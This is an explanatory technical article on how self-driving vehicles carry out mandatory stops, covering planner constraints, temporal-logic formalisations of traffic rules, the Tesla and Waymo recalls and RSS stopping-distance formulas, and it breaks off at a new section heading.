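# Mandatory stopping in self-driving vehicles: hard safety rules, motion planning and perception failures

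## Kinds of mandatory stop and the parts of the system that carry them out

A self-driving vehicle carries an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all of the driving within its approved conditions. Many of the system's decisions allow some latitude, such as how fast to take a bend, how much room to leave a cyclist and when to change lanes. But the vehicle must stop when a person stands in its path, when the traffic light is red, when a school bus has its stop arm out and when a police officer raises a hand. Engineers have to turn each of these mandatory stops into something a computer can detect and act on, in a vehicle that may have nobody at the wheel. Such vehicles are already in commercial service. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports more than 200 million miles of autonomous driving in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*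 (2026).

### Driverless operation and SAE Level 4

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) has six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. The level depends on the roles the design assigns to the human and the system, not on what either does in practice, so a person using adaptive cruise control is still the driver even if they stop watching the road.

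NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), under which the US road safety regulator collects crash reports, restates the levels. At Level 2 the system can steer and brake at the same time, but the human must remain fully engaged in the driving. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task in some circumstances, and the human must be ready to take over on request. As long as a Level 4 system stays within its operating scope (the roads, speeds, weather and times in which it is approved to drive), no human needs to be ready to take over, and anyone on board is a passenger. The term ADS applies only to Levels 3 to 5.

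At Level 4, no human can be counted on to brake. The passenger may be asleep or in the back seat, or there may be no passenger, since the ISO/SAE definition of driverless operation includes empty vehicles. The vehicle may also have no brake pedal. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) proposes to exempt ADS vehicles without manual driving controls from the rules on windscreen wipers and defrosters. Operators employ remote assistants, but they provide information or advice, and there is no time for that when a child runs into the road.

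Some services fall in between. When Tesla began its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, it put a safety driver in the passenger seat and had remote staff who could potentially intervene, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Tesla sells software from the same family to private owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and the driver remains responsible throughout. If the software misses a red light, a supervising driver can still stop the car, at least in principle, whereas a driverless car will enter the junction unless another part of the vehicle catches the error.

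### From sensor to brake

Suppose a driverless car approaches a crossing and a pedestrian steps off the kerb. In the classical design, which engineers call modular, a chain of separate parts makes the car brake. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe what each part does. The figures below are only illustrative.

First, cameras supply images, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed. A localisation step works out where the car is on its map. Perception then turns the sensor data into a description of objects, signals and free space. It might list the pedestrian as a person 30 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right of the car's path, moving left at 1.4 metres per second.

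Prediction estimates from that entry where the person will go over the next few seconds. If she keeps walking, she will be in the car's path in about a second and a half. The planner uses this forecast to choose the car's path and speed. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides the planner's work into choosing a route to the destination, a behaviour such as following or yielding, and a trajectory, which is a series of positions, each with a time. Here the behaviour is to yield, and the trajectory brings the car to a stop before the crossing. Control converts the trajectory into brake commands. The whole chain repeats many times a second, so each new measurement can change the plan.

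Each part works only with what the previous part passes on. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that an object detector typically passes on a box and a class label and drops other details of the scene that might have helped the planner. Small mistakes can also grow as they pass down the chain. In Kapse's example, a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that engineers often tune perception to score well on detection measures that have little to do with good planning. A detector with an excellent average score can still miss a pedestrian the vehicle needs to avoid.

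A modular system is comparatively easy to investigate. If the car failed to brake for a pedestrian, engineers can check whether she was on the object list. If she was, the fault lies in a later module.

### End-to-end learned drivers

An end-to-end learned driver replaces the chain with one model trained for the final driving task. In the strictest version, a single neural network takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration, or a path for the car to follow. Training adjusts the entire network according to the quality of the resulting driving, so nobody has to specify what information perception should pass to the planner. Nebot and Berrio Perez identify version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as the company's first system to work this way, and say it removed thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

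Developers usually train such a network first to imitate human drivers and then to improve on them through trial and error in simulation and on difficult cases. The network learns to stop at red lights because the drivers in its training data did so and because training rewarded it for stopping. There may be no line of code that links a red light to stopping. If many drivers in the data rolled slowly through stop signs, the network would tend to learn that habit too.

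Supporters of end-to-end networks argue that no team can write rules for every situation on a city street. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that by 2024–2025 these networks had begun to surpass modular systems in performance and passenger comfort. Neither measure covers how often a vehicle stops when it must, and much of the experience comes from cars with a supervising driver. Waymo argues that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system reached a decision. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Waymo has an interest in this criticism because it competes with companies that use end-to-end systems, but independent reviewers such as Hu and colleagues also find that opacity makes verification and debugging very hard.

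The two designs overlap a good deal. Guan and colleagues count many systems as end-to-end even if they keep an internal map of the scene or a set of tracked objects, as long as training shapes these to serve the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed model that the company trains as a whole but that also produces explicit objects and road elements. A separate layer uses these to check each proposed path. For mandatory stops, these explicit outputs matter more than whether the system is called end-to-end, because a rule about red lights can be applied only if some part of the system explicitly represents a red light.

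### Four reasons to stop

To stop for **an object in the path**, the ADS needs to establish that something solid is there, where it is and how it is moving, but not what it is. A fallen ladder, a deer and a mattress all require braking, and a lidar return from an unfamiliar shape is enough to justify it. Recognition still helps, because a pedestrian may change direction and a drifting plastic bag is harmless, but waiting for a confident label before braking makes the task harder than necessary.

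**Legal signals** can require a vehicle to stop even when the road ahead is clear, so the system has to recognise the signal and read its state. A traffic light has the same shape whether it is red or green, so Waymo relies on cameras for the colour and on lidar for the geometry. The system must also know which light governs its own lane, and a detailed map can help with this. Similarly, perception may detect a school bus as a large vehicle but fail to register its extended stop arm. Obstacle detection would not then stop the vehicle, because the lane beside the bus is clear.

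**A person's command.** A raised palm can mean "stop", "thank you" or something unrelated to the car. The system has to work out who is making the gesture, with what authority and to whom. An officer's signal may contradict the traffic light. Waymo uses vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, to interpret hand signals at the site of a collision. It finds them too slow for real-time control and weak on spatial awareness, so they supply hints to a faster system that does the driving. Those hints may come too late when a command needs an immediate response.

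**The system's own inability to continue.** A sensor may fail, or heavy rain may take the vehicle outside its operating scope. Looking at the road will not always reveal this, so the perception system has to report drops in its own performance, such as a dirty camera seeing only half as far as usual. The vehicle should then reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. At Level 3 the system can first request that the human take over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains that at Level 4 the ADS itself must bring the vehicle to that state, and ISO/SAE give a complete power failure as an example. Some of the equipment that performs this stop must therefore keep working after the main system has failed.

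Real situations do not always fit one category. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) recognises that if officers direct a driverless truck off the freeway and onto a road outside its operating scope, obeying may require the truck to move to a minimal risk condition. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes past it may be physically clear, but the sensible response is to turn around or take another route, which the system can recognise only if it understands the scene.

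### Hard constraints and soft costs

Someone with a severe nut allergy who is choosing lunch will weigh price, taste and distance, and may pay more for a café around the corner. These are soft costs, because doing better on one can make up for doing worse on another. The allergy is a hard constraint, because no discount makes a dish with nuts acceptable.

Planners contain both. In a condensed version of the standard form that Hu and colleagues give, the planner looks for the sequence of controls $u$ (steering and acceleration) with the lowest total cost $J$:

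$$\text{minimise } J(x,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k) \ \text{ and } \ x_k \in \Omega_{free} \ \text{ at every step } k,$$

along with upper and lower limits on the states and controls. Here $x_k$ is the state of the vehicle at step $k$, including its position and speed, and $f$ is a model of how the vehicle responds to its controls. $J$ adds up the soft costs, such as delay and discomfort. $\Omega_{free}$ is the set of states in which the vehicle touches nothing. A trajectory that leaves this set is out of the running, however quick or comfortable it may be.

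Designers can treat a red light as a soft cost or a hard constraint. Suppose they set a penalty of 50 for crossing the stop line, and the braking needed to stop on a given approach carries a discomfort penalty of 60. The planner will then drive through the light, because that gives the lower total. A penalty of 1,000 would fix this case, but some other combination of costs might exceed it. If the designers instead use a hard constraint, removing every state beyond the stop line from the permitted set while the light is red, the planner can choose only how to stop. But if the light changes so late that no permitted trajectory exists, the system needs a fallback prepared in advance.

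A hard constraint is also only as reliable as the perception and prediction outputs from which the planner computes $\Omega_{free}$. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner treats the space she occupies as free, and a path through her satisfies every constraint. Some planners allow for uncertainty explicitly. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists "chance constraints", which keep the probability of a collision below a chosen limit rather than treating the forecast as certain, among the options.

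A learned driver has no such constraints unless its developers add them. According to Hu and colleagues, developers commonly limit learning to higher-level decisions and keep a conventional planner underneath as a safeguard. Waymo describes its separate checking layer as a "hard backstop" that tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo also says this layer is AI-based, so calling it a hard backstop does not establish that the limits hold in every case.

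### Four ways a stop can fail

Safety engineers have a method for finding out how a command such as "brake" can go wrong. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, the analyst lists the losses to avoid, draws the control structure, looks for undesired control actions and then writes constraints that would eliminate them. SAE International has used it to derive safety principles for automated driving. For a mandatory stop, the undesired actions come down to these:

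- The stop never begins. Perception may have missed the pedestrian, or prediction may have had her waiting at the kerb. The planner may also have had the right information and treated the stop as a cost worth paying.
- The stop begins too late. The system detects the hazard, but only once the remaining distance is shorter than the vehicle needs at its speed. A few tenths of a second spent settling on a label can be enough.
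- The stop ends too early. The vehicle halts correctly and then moves off while the reason to stop still holds, as when Waymo vehicles stopped for school buses and then drove past them. The fault here lies in the release condition, that is, what must be true before a stopped vehicle may move again.
- The stop happens where it creates danger, for example on a railway crossing, in a fast lane or across the exit of a fire station. A false detection can have the same result if the car brakes hard for nothing and the driver behind cannot react in time.

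Remedies for missed stops and unnecessary stops can conflict. A vehicle that brakes at the slightest sign of an obstacle will miss fewer pedestrians but will also stop needlessly more often in fast lanes. Crash records don't fully capture this tradeoff because NHTSA defines a reportable crash by physical impact. For example, a car that drives past a school bus's extended stop arm when no child is crossing has missed a mandatory stop but generates no crash report.

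## Writing the stopping rule so that a machine can check it

Traffic law leaves some judgments to drivers, such as how close is too close to a school bus. Engineers must replace each of these judgments with a number or a yes-or-no test before a computer can apply the rule. The planner can then use the rule to choose a trajectory. A separate program can also check recorded drives against the rule and find missed stops, even those that caused no crash.

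### The Texas school bus law as a set of tests

Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* sets out when a driver must stop for a school bus. It breaks down as follows.

| Part of the rule | What the law provides | What the system must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any driver approaching, from either direction, a bus that has stopped on the highway for a student to get on or off | The bus is stationary and the vehicle is heading towards it |
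| Where | Before reaching the bus | The front bumper has not passed the nearer end of the bus |
| On what signal | The bus is operating its visual signal | The red lights are flashing |
| Until when | The bus moves off, its driver signals the motorist to proceed, or the visual signal stops | At least one of these has happened |
| Exceptions | On a highway with separate roadways, the bus is on the other roadway, or it is in a loading zone on a controlled-access highway where pedestrians may not cross | The type of road, what divides it and where the bus is standing |

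Some of these tests require decisions that the statute leaves open. No sensor can measure why a bus driver has stopped, so the system has to treat the signal as proof that a student is getting on or off. TMCEC's *School Buses and School Zones* (2020), a guide from the body that trains Texas municipal courts, describes the signal as flashing red lights. A system that also waited to detect the stop arm would brake late, or not at all if a parked van hid the arm.

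The exceptions depend largely on the map. A physical barrier, a clearly marked dividing section or a strip that vehicles may not use makes two separate roadways, but a left-turn lane alone does not. Traffic in both directions therefore has to stop on a five-lane road with a turn lane in the middle. If the map labels that road "divided", the rule will be switched off for oncoming vehicles, and an oncoming self-driving car will drive past the bus even though its perception is working perfectly.

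The bus driver's signal to proceed is probably the hardest condition to detect, but designers can leave it out of the rule. The vehicle would then sometimes wait longer than the law requires, whereas a vehicle that misreads a wave could start moving while a child is crossing.

### Adding time with temporal logic

Ordinary logic deals with statements that are true or false at a single moment, so it can't easily express "may not proceed until". Temporal logic adds operators for what must hold over time. The school bus rule needs two of them:

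- $\mathbf{G}\,p$ ("globally") means that $p$ holds at every moment from now on.
- $p\,\mathbf{W}\,q$ ("weak until") means that $p$ holds until $q$ becomes true. If $q$ never becomes true, $p$ has to hold to the end of the recording.

Let $D$ stand for the conditions that create the duty to stop, and $R$ for the release condition:

$$D = \textit{approaching} \land \textit{busStopped} \land \textit{redLights} \land \neg\textit{exempt}$$

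$$R = \textit{busMoves} \lor \textit{driverSignals} \lor \neg\textit{redLights}$$

The symbols $\land$, $\lor$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". The rule then takes two lines:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(D \rightarrow (\neg\textit{reachBus}\ \mathbf{W}\ (\textit{standstill} \lor R))\big)$$

$$\mathbf{G}\big((D \land \textit{standstill}) \rightarrow (\textit{standstill}\ \mathbf{W}\ R)\big)$$

Under the first line, a vehicle subject to the duty may not reach the bus until the vehicle has stopped or the duty has ended. Under the second, it must stay stopped until the release condition is true. Waymo's school bus recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned vehicles that moved off while the bus was still signalling. Those that had fully stopped complied with the first line but violated the second.

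Writing the rule this way raises questions that a human driver would hardly notice. If a car stops 40 metres back in a queue and then moves up 3 metres, it breaks the second line, but a court might not call that "proceeding". A looser version would let the car creep forward as long as it did not reach the bus. The lights may also come on when the car is 5 metres away and cannot stop in time. The Texas text has no exemption for this, so the engineers have to decide how the checker should score it.

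Researchers have been translating traffic rules into formal logic for years, but only in pieces. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, reviewed earlier work and found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules. They classed many of the earlier attempts as linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not how long something must last. A stop-sign rule with a minimum waiting time needs a logic that can express duration.

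### A stop-sign rule and its robustness value

Such a rule comes from Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They translated German intersection law, drawing on court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers. With shortened names, their stop-sign rule is:

$$\mathbf{G}\Big((\textit{passLine} \land \textit{stopSign} \land \neg\textit{trafficLight}) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\big(\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,3\,\mathrm{s}]}(\textit{lineInFront} \land \textit{standstill})\big)\Big)$$

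$\mathbf{O}$ ("once") means that something was true at least once before, and the subscript on the inner $\mathbf{G}$ limits it to a window of 3 seconds. Whenever a car passes a stop line that has a stop sign and no working traffic light, it must already have stood still for 3 seconds with the line less than 1.0 metre ahead. Speeds of up to 0.1 metres per second count as standing still, to allow for measurement error.

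The researchers chose these numbers themselves. Texas law, for example, requires a stop at a stop sign but sets no minimum time, so a driver who comes to a full stop for 2 seconds can obey the law and still violate the formula.

When Maierhofer and colleagues tested the rule on traffic recorded at two German intersections, about 90% of vehicles complied. That figure includes vehicles that never passed a stop sign, which were the majority and which the formula automatically counts as compliant. The rate among drivers who faced a sign must therefore have been lower. Drivers who broke the rule typically rolled through at low speed or stopped on or just past the line.

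The checker returns only true or false, so a car that stops 5 centimetres too far forward gets the same result as one that never slows down. Signal temporal logic, a related language, can also give a robustness value, the margin by which a drive meets or breaks the rule. Each test in the rule yields a margin that is positive if the car passes and negative if it fails. "And" takes the smallest margin among its parts, because all of them must hold. $\mathbf{G}$ likewise takes the smallest margin over its time window, while $\mathbf{O}$ takes the largest, because its condition needs to hold at only one moment in the window.

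For the stop sign, let $v$ be the car's speed and $d$ the distance from its front bumper to the line. Metres and metres per second can't be compared directly, so each margin is divided here by its own threshold. The conditions to the left of the arrow only settle whether the rule applies. Once it does, the value is

$$\rho = \max_{\text{3 s windows}}\ \min_{\text{times in window}}\ \min\left(\frac{0.1-|v|}{0.1},\ \frac{d}{1.0},\ \frac{1.0-d}{1.0}\right).$$

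Two invented drives illustrate the rule. In the one that passes, the car stops with its bumper 0.4 metres before the line and stays there for 3.5 seconds. Sensor noise makes its measured speed reach up to 0.02 metres per second. The speed margin is $(0.1-0.02)/0.1 = 0.8$, and the two distance margins are 0.4 and 0.6. The robustness value is the smallest of these, $+0.4$, which corresponds to the 0.4 metres between the bumper and the line.

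In the failing drive, the car rolls through at a steady 2.5 metres per second, so its speed margin is $(0.1-2.5)/0.1 = -24$ in every window. The distance margins are also negative, because the car covers 7.5 metres in 3 seconds, but the lowest in the best window is $-3.25$. The speed margin is lower, so the robustness value is $-24$.

The sign of this value is more reliable than its size, which depends on the scaling. If the engineers had divided the speed margin by 1 metre per second instead of 0.1, the scaled speed margin would have been $-2.4$. Distance would then have been the weakest part, giving a result of $-3.25$ for the same drive. Values are therefore comparable only between drives scored with the same scaling. When the scaling is fixed, testers can use a search program to look for scenarios that push the value towards zero and then below it.

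The published rules leave out much of what a driverless car must stop for. Maierhofer and colleagues excluded police signals, pedestrians, cyclists and buses, and assumed an unobstructed view of the intersection.

### Tesla's rolling stop

A rule can also be precise and still permit the wrong thing. In October 2020 Tesla released a "rolling stop" feature to users of the Full Self-Driving beta. According to Tesla's defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the feature let the car travel through an all-way-stop intersection at between 0.1 and 5.6 miles per hour without first stopping. The upper figure is 2.5 metres per second, the speed of the failing drive above.

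The car could roll through a stop sign without stopping completely only if seven conditions held. The driver had to have switched the feature on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour. Every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and visibility had to be sufficient. The car also had to have detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition failed, the car would come to a complete stop.

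Many human drivers probably treat an empty junction this way, but the Texas stop-sign law, for one, makes no exception for it. The conditions also depend on what the car has detected, which may differ from what is there. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the same error allows it to skip the stop that would have given its sensors more time to find her.

Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the feature. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no related collisions or injuries. No component had malfunctioned. A checker built from Tesla's specification would have passed these rolling stops, so the checker's rule has to come from the law rather than from the design under test.

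Incomplete stops came up again a year later, when Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla was recalling all 362,758 vehicles with the beta software. The recall notice included failure to come to a complete stop among its examples.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Suppose a car encounters an obstacle too late to stop, and the only way around it crosses a double solid line. The car cannot obey both the rule against collisions and the rule against crossing the line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for such cases that was developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy.

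In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might return the number of seconds the car spent above the limit. The designers then rank the rules. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(y) < r(x), \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

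In other words, wherever $y$ does better on some rule, $x$ must do better on a higher-ranked one. The car crosses the double line because avoiding the collision ranks higher. If a rulebook ranks stopping at a red light above comfort, the car can't run the light to avoid discomfort, however severe. With soft penalties, enough discomfort could outweigh the red light.

The ranking can be partial, so designers may leave two rules unranked against each other. In one of the paper's examples, a car faces an obstacle in its lane. It can stay blocked behind the obstacle (a), pass close to it within the lane (b), cross the lane boundary to keep more clearance (c), or do the same by a longer path (d). "Don't get blocked" ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between those two but are not ranked against each other. Options b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better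 than d because it is shorter. But b and c cannot be compared, because each is better on one of the two unranked rules. Option b would be best if the designers ranked lane keeping above clearance, and c would be best if they ranked clearance higher.

Now suppose the obstacle is a school bus with its red lights flashing. The rulebook above ranks waiting behind it last among the four choices. The designers have to add a rule against passing the bus and rank it above "don't get blocked", which makes waiting the best choice.

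Engineers who add that rule late need to recheck behaviour they had already settled. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook: ranking rules that had no order between them, merging rules of equal rank in a suitable way, and adding a new rule at the bottom. A mandatory stop has to go near the top, so the proof does not cover it.

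A high-ranking rule is not necessarily a hard constraint, because any rule above it can override it. Censi and colleagues deliberately avoid treating any outcome as forbidden, because sometimes every option is bad and the vehicle still has to choose the least bad one. This prevents the planner from being left with no permitted trajectory, but much then depends on ranking the rules correctly.

A weakness of strict ranking is that a tiny gain on a higher rule justifies any violation of a lower one. If clearance from debris ranked above staying out of closed lanes, a car could enter a work zone to gain an extra 10 centimetres of clearance. Designers can limit this by counting the clearance rule as fully met beyond a set distance. The planner must still find a trajectory that obeys the ranking.

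### Waymo's construction-zone recalls

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers a defect that Waymo reported in June 2026 in 3,871 units of its fifth-generation ADS, all capable of driverless freeway driving. Waymo said vehicles could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It attributed this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone, so the defect may have involved an error in ranking.

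The report lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven vehicles on 18 May drove between lane closure cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to conduct a recall.

Waymo promised software improvements in general terms when it first filed the report with NHTSA on 17 June, and gave more detail in the amended version of 2 July. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them more appropriately against other freeway hazards, and slow the vehicle when it might be inside one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and allow more remote assistance. It began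 resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and every affected vehicle had the software by 29 June.

Neither version makes clear which cause applied in which event. For the six Phoenix events, Waymo wrote that the vehicles did not recognise the closure signs, which suggests a perception failure. For the seven Bay Area events, it repeated the "and/or" wording for the whole group, so some or all of those vehicles may have missed the closure, and some or all may have registered it but ranked something else higher. Waymo did not name the "other freeway hazards" and left the cause-of-defect field blank. Because the remedy changed both recognition and ranking, Waymo presumably found faults in both. Some press coverage, such as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, mentioned only the failure to recognise closures.

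Engineers with access to the driving logs could separate the two causes by checking the rule $\mathbf{G}(\neg\textit{inClosedLane})$, "never be in a closed lane", against two descriptions of the scene. One is the description the vehicle's perception produced at the time, and the other is a corrected version that people labelled from the sensor data. If the vehicle breaks the rule in both, its own description included the closure and it drove in anyway, so the fault lies in the ranking or elsewhere in the planner. If it breaks the rule only in the corrected version, perception missed the closure.

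The June remedy did not end the problem. On 5 November three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson calling the vehicles "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News reported the DMV's view that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions.

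Waymo filed a second recall, 26E086, on 19 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's summary of the filing, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. It reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, with both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo said none of the events caused a collision or injury.

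In the company's account, as reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a vehicle may in unusual circumstances enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. That wording again does not separate a missed closure from a wrong ranking. It does suggest that "never enter" is only half of the rule. The other half would be something like

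$$\mathbf{G}\big(\textit{inClosedLane} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}(\textit{leftLane} \lor \textit{safelyStopped})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}$ means "at some moment within the next $T$ seconds". Someone has to choose $T$, and to decide whether stopping among construction workers and machinery counts as safe.

The California order covers more than the closed-lane recall. A traffic break doesn't close a lane, so a car could obey both parts of the closed-lane rule and still try to overtake the police. The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's vehicles can detect and respond to both emergency vehicles and construction zones before it considers lifting the ban. Waymo was still working on the closed-lane remedy when it announced the second recall, and it had already suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

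## Calculating how early the vehicle must detect a reason to stop

A correct stopping rule helps only if the vehicle detects the reason to stop while it still has room to stop. Engineers can calculate the distance it needs from its speed, response time and braking rate. They can then work out how far ahead the vehicle must detect a reason to stop and, where its view is limited, how slowly it must drive.

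### Stopping distance

A stop has two phases. During the response time $\rho$, which runs from detection until the brakes take hold, the car carries on at speed $v$ and covers $v\rho$. It then slows at a constant braking rate $a$. This takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/2a$:

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

For a car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², this gives

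$$15.6 \times 0.5 + \frac{15.6^2}{2 \times 4} = 7.8 + 30.4 = 38.2 \text{ m}.$$

The perception system must therefore report the pedestrian or red light at least 38.2 metres before the point where the car must be stopped. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so this minimum distance is much longer on faster roads.

| Speed | Covered during 0.5 s response | Total, braking at 4 m/s² | Total, braking at 7 m/s² |
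|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 3.8 m | 11.0 m | 7.9 m |
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 21.2 m | 14.5 m |
| 35 mph | 7.8 m | 38.2 m | 25.2 m |
| 65 mph | 14.5 m | 120.1 m | 74.8 m |

The last column assumes hard braking on a dry road. UN rules for automated lane keeping, as quoted in an overview of an IEEE standard (IEEE, 2022), class any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. A car that braked at 7 m/s² for every red light would be uncomfortable to ride in and hard for drivers behind to follow safely.

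At 35 mph, each second of delay in recognising the hazard adds 15.6 metres to the distance the car needs to stop, so a one-second delay increases it from 38.2 to 53.8 metres. If the car has only 38.2 metres, it will still be travelling at about 25 mph when it reaches the pedestrian. A perception system can lose that second by waiting until it can classify an object confidently, or because a detection flickers on and off between camera frames.

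### The safe-distance formula of RSS

The object ahead is often another car, which may itself brake. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for this and other situations. They worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and wanted to express the legal duty of care mathematically. That duty requires drivers to allow for other people's reasonable mistakes, but not for everything that could conceivably happen.

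For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{\alpha\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + \alpha\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $\alpha$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time. It may still be carrying out an earlier command to speed up, so the first two terms give the furthest it can travel before it brakes.
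- $b_r$ is the least braking the rear car will apply after that. The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached.
- $b_f$ is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping, which the rear car can also use.
- If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

For a stationary object $v_f$ is zero and the last term disappears. With up to 2 m/s² of acceleration allowed during the response, the 35 mph case becomes

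$$7.8 + 0.25 + \frac{16.6^2}{8} = 42.5 \text{ m},$$

which is 4.3 metres more than the simple calculation. Nearly all of the increase comes from having to brake from 16.6 m/s instead of 15.6.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous once the gap falls below $d_{\min}$. For the next $\rho$ seconds, the rear car may accelerate no faster than the limit. After that it must brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it may not set off. A car that always responds this way will not hit the one ahead, as long as the front car brakes no harder than expected and does not reverse. This is because a collision can only follow a dangerous moment, and the formula leaves enough room to stop from the first such moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked version of the proof.

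### Choosing the braking rates

The formula gives a larger safe gap when designers make more cautious assumptions. Suppose both cars are travelling at 35 mph and the other values stay as above. If the designers expect the front car to brake at no more than 5 m/s², the safe gap is 18.2 metres. According to IEEE's overview, German rules allow them to assume a maximum of 10 m/s², which gives a gap of 30.3 metres. If they assume that the front car could stop instantly, the gap is 42.5 metres, the same as for a wall.

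A car following at 18.2 metres may hit the car in front if that car brakes at 10 m/s². Increasing the distance to 42.5 metres in city traffic encourages other drivers to move into the gap, and the car must brake again each time to restore the distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and want regulators to set the values, because these determine what every driver may expect of others.

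The rear car's braking rate, $b_r$, involves a similar choice. Raising it from 4 to 7 m/s² cuts the distance needed to stop for a stationary object from 42.5 to 27.7 metres, so the car can keep shorter gaps and approach junctions faster. But the car then has to brake at 7 m/s² every time, whatever the condition of its tyres and the road.

*Vision Zero* (2019), a later Mobileye paper, defends the model's emphasis on practical driving, arguing that overly defensive driving would block traffic and limit how widely the technology could spread. It also adapts RSS to help human drivers, using a braking profile meant to brake preventively. The paper's mathematical guarantee still depends on everyone else complying with RSS.

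### Perception errors and RSS

RSS assumes that the measured positions and speeds of other road users are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say they focus on "nominal" safety, meaning whether the vehicle makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work without error. If perception places a pedestrian 5 metres further away than she is, the car will start braking 5 metres too late while appearing to satisfy the formula.

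*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) emphasizes that, in a real vehicle, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) equations need correct measurements, and the car also needs some knowledge of the road, the vehicle in front and its own condition.

The Mobileye researchers reply that sensing needs a separate safety argument. They propose having at least two independent subsystems able to detect any given object, and say developers can test each one offline on recorded driving. Separating sensing from planning is reasonable, since a planner can make a bad decision even with perfect information. But the low combined failure rate they hope for depends on the subsystems failing independently, and thick fog can degrade cameras and lidar together. Other researchers have tried to include sensing errors in the model itself. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction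 to the subject, cites a version of RSS designed to account for perceptual uncertainty.

### Wet roads and slopes

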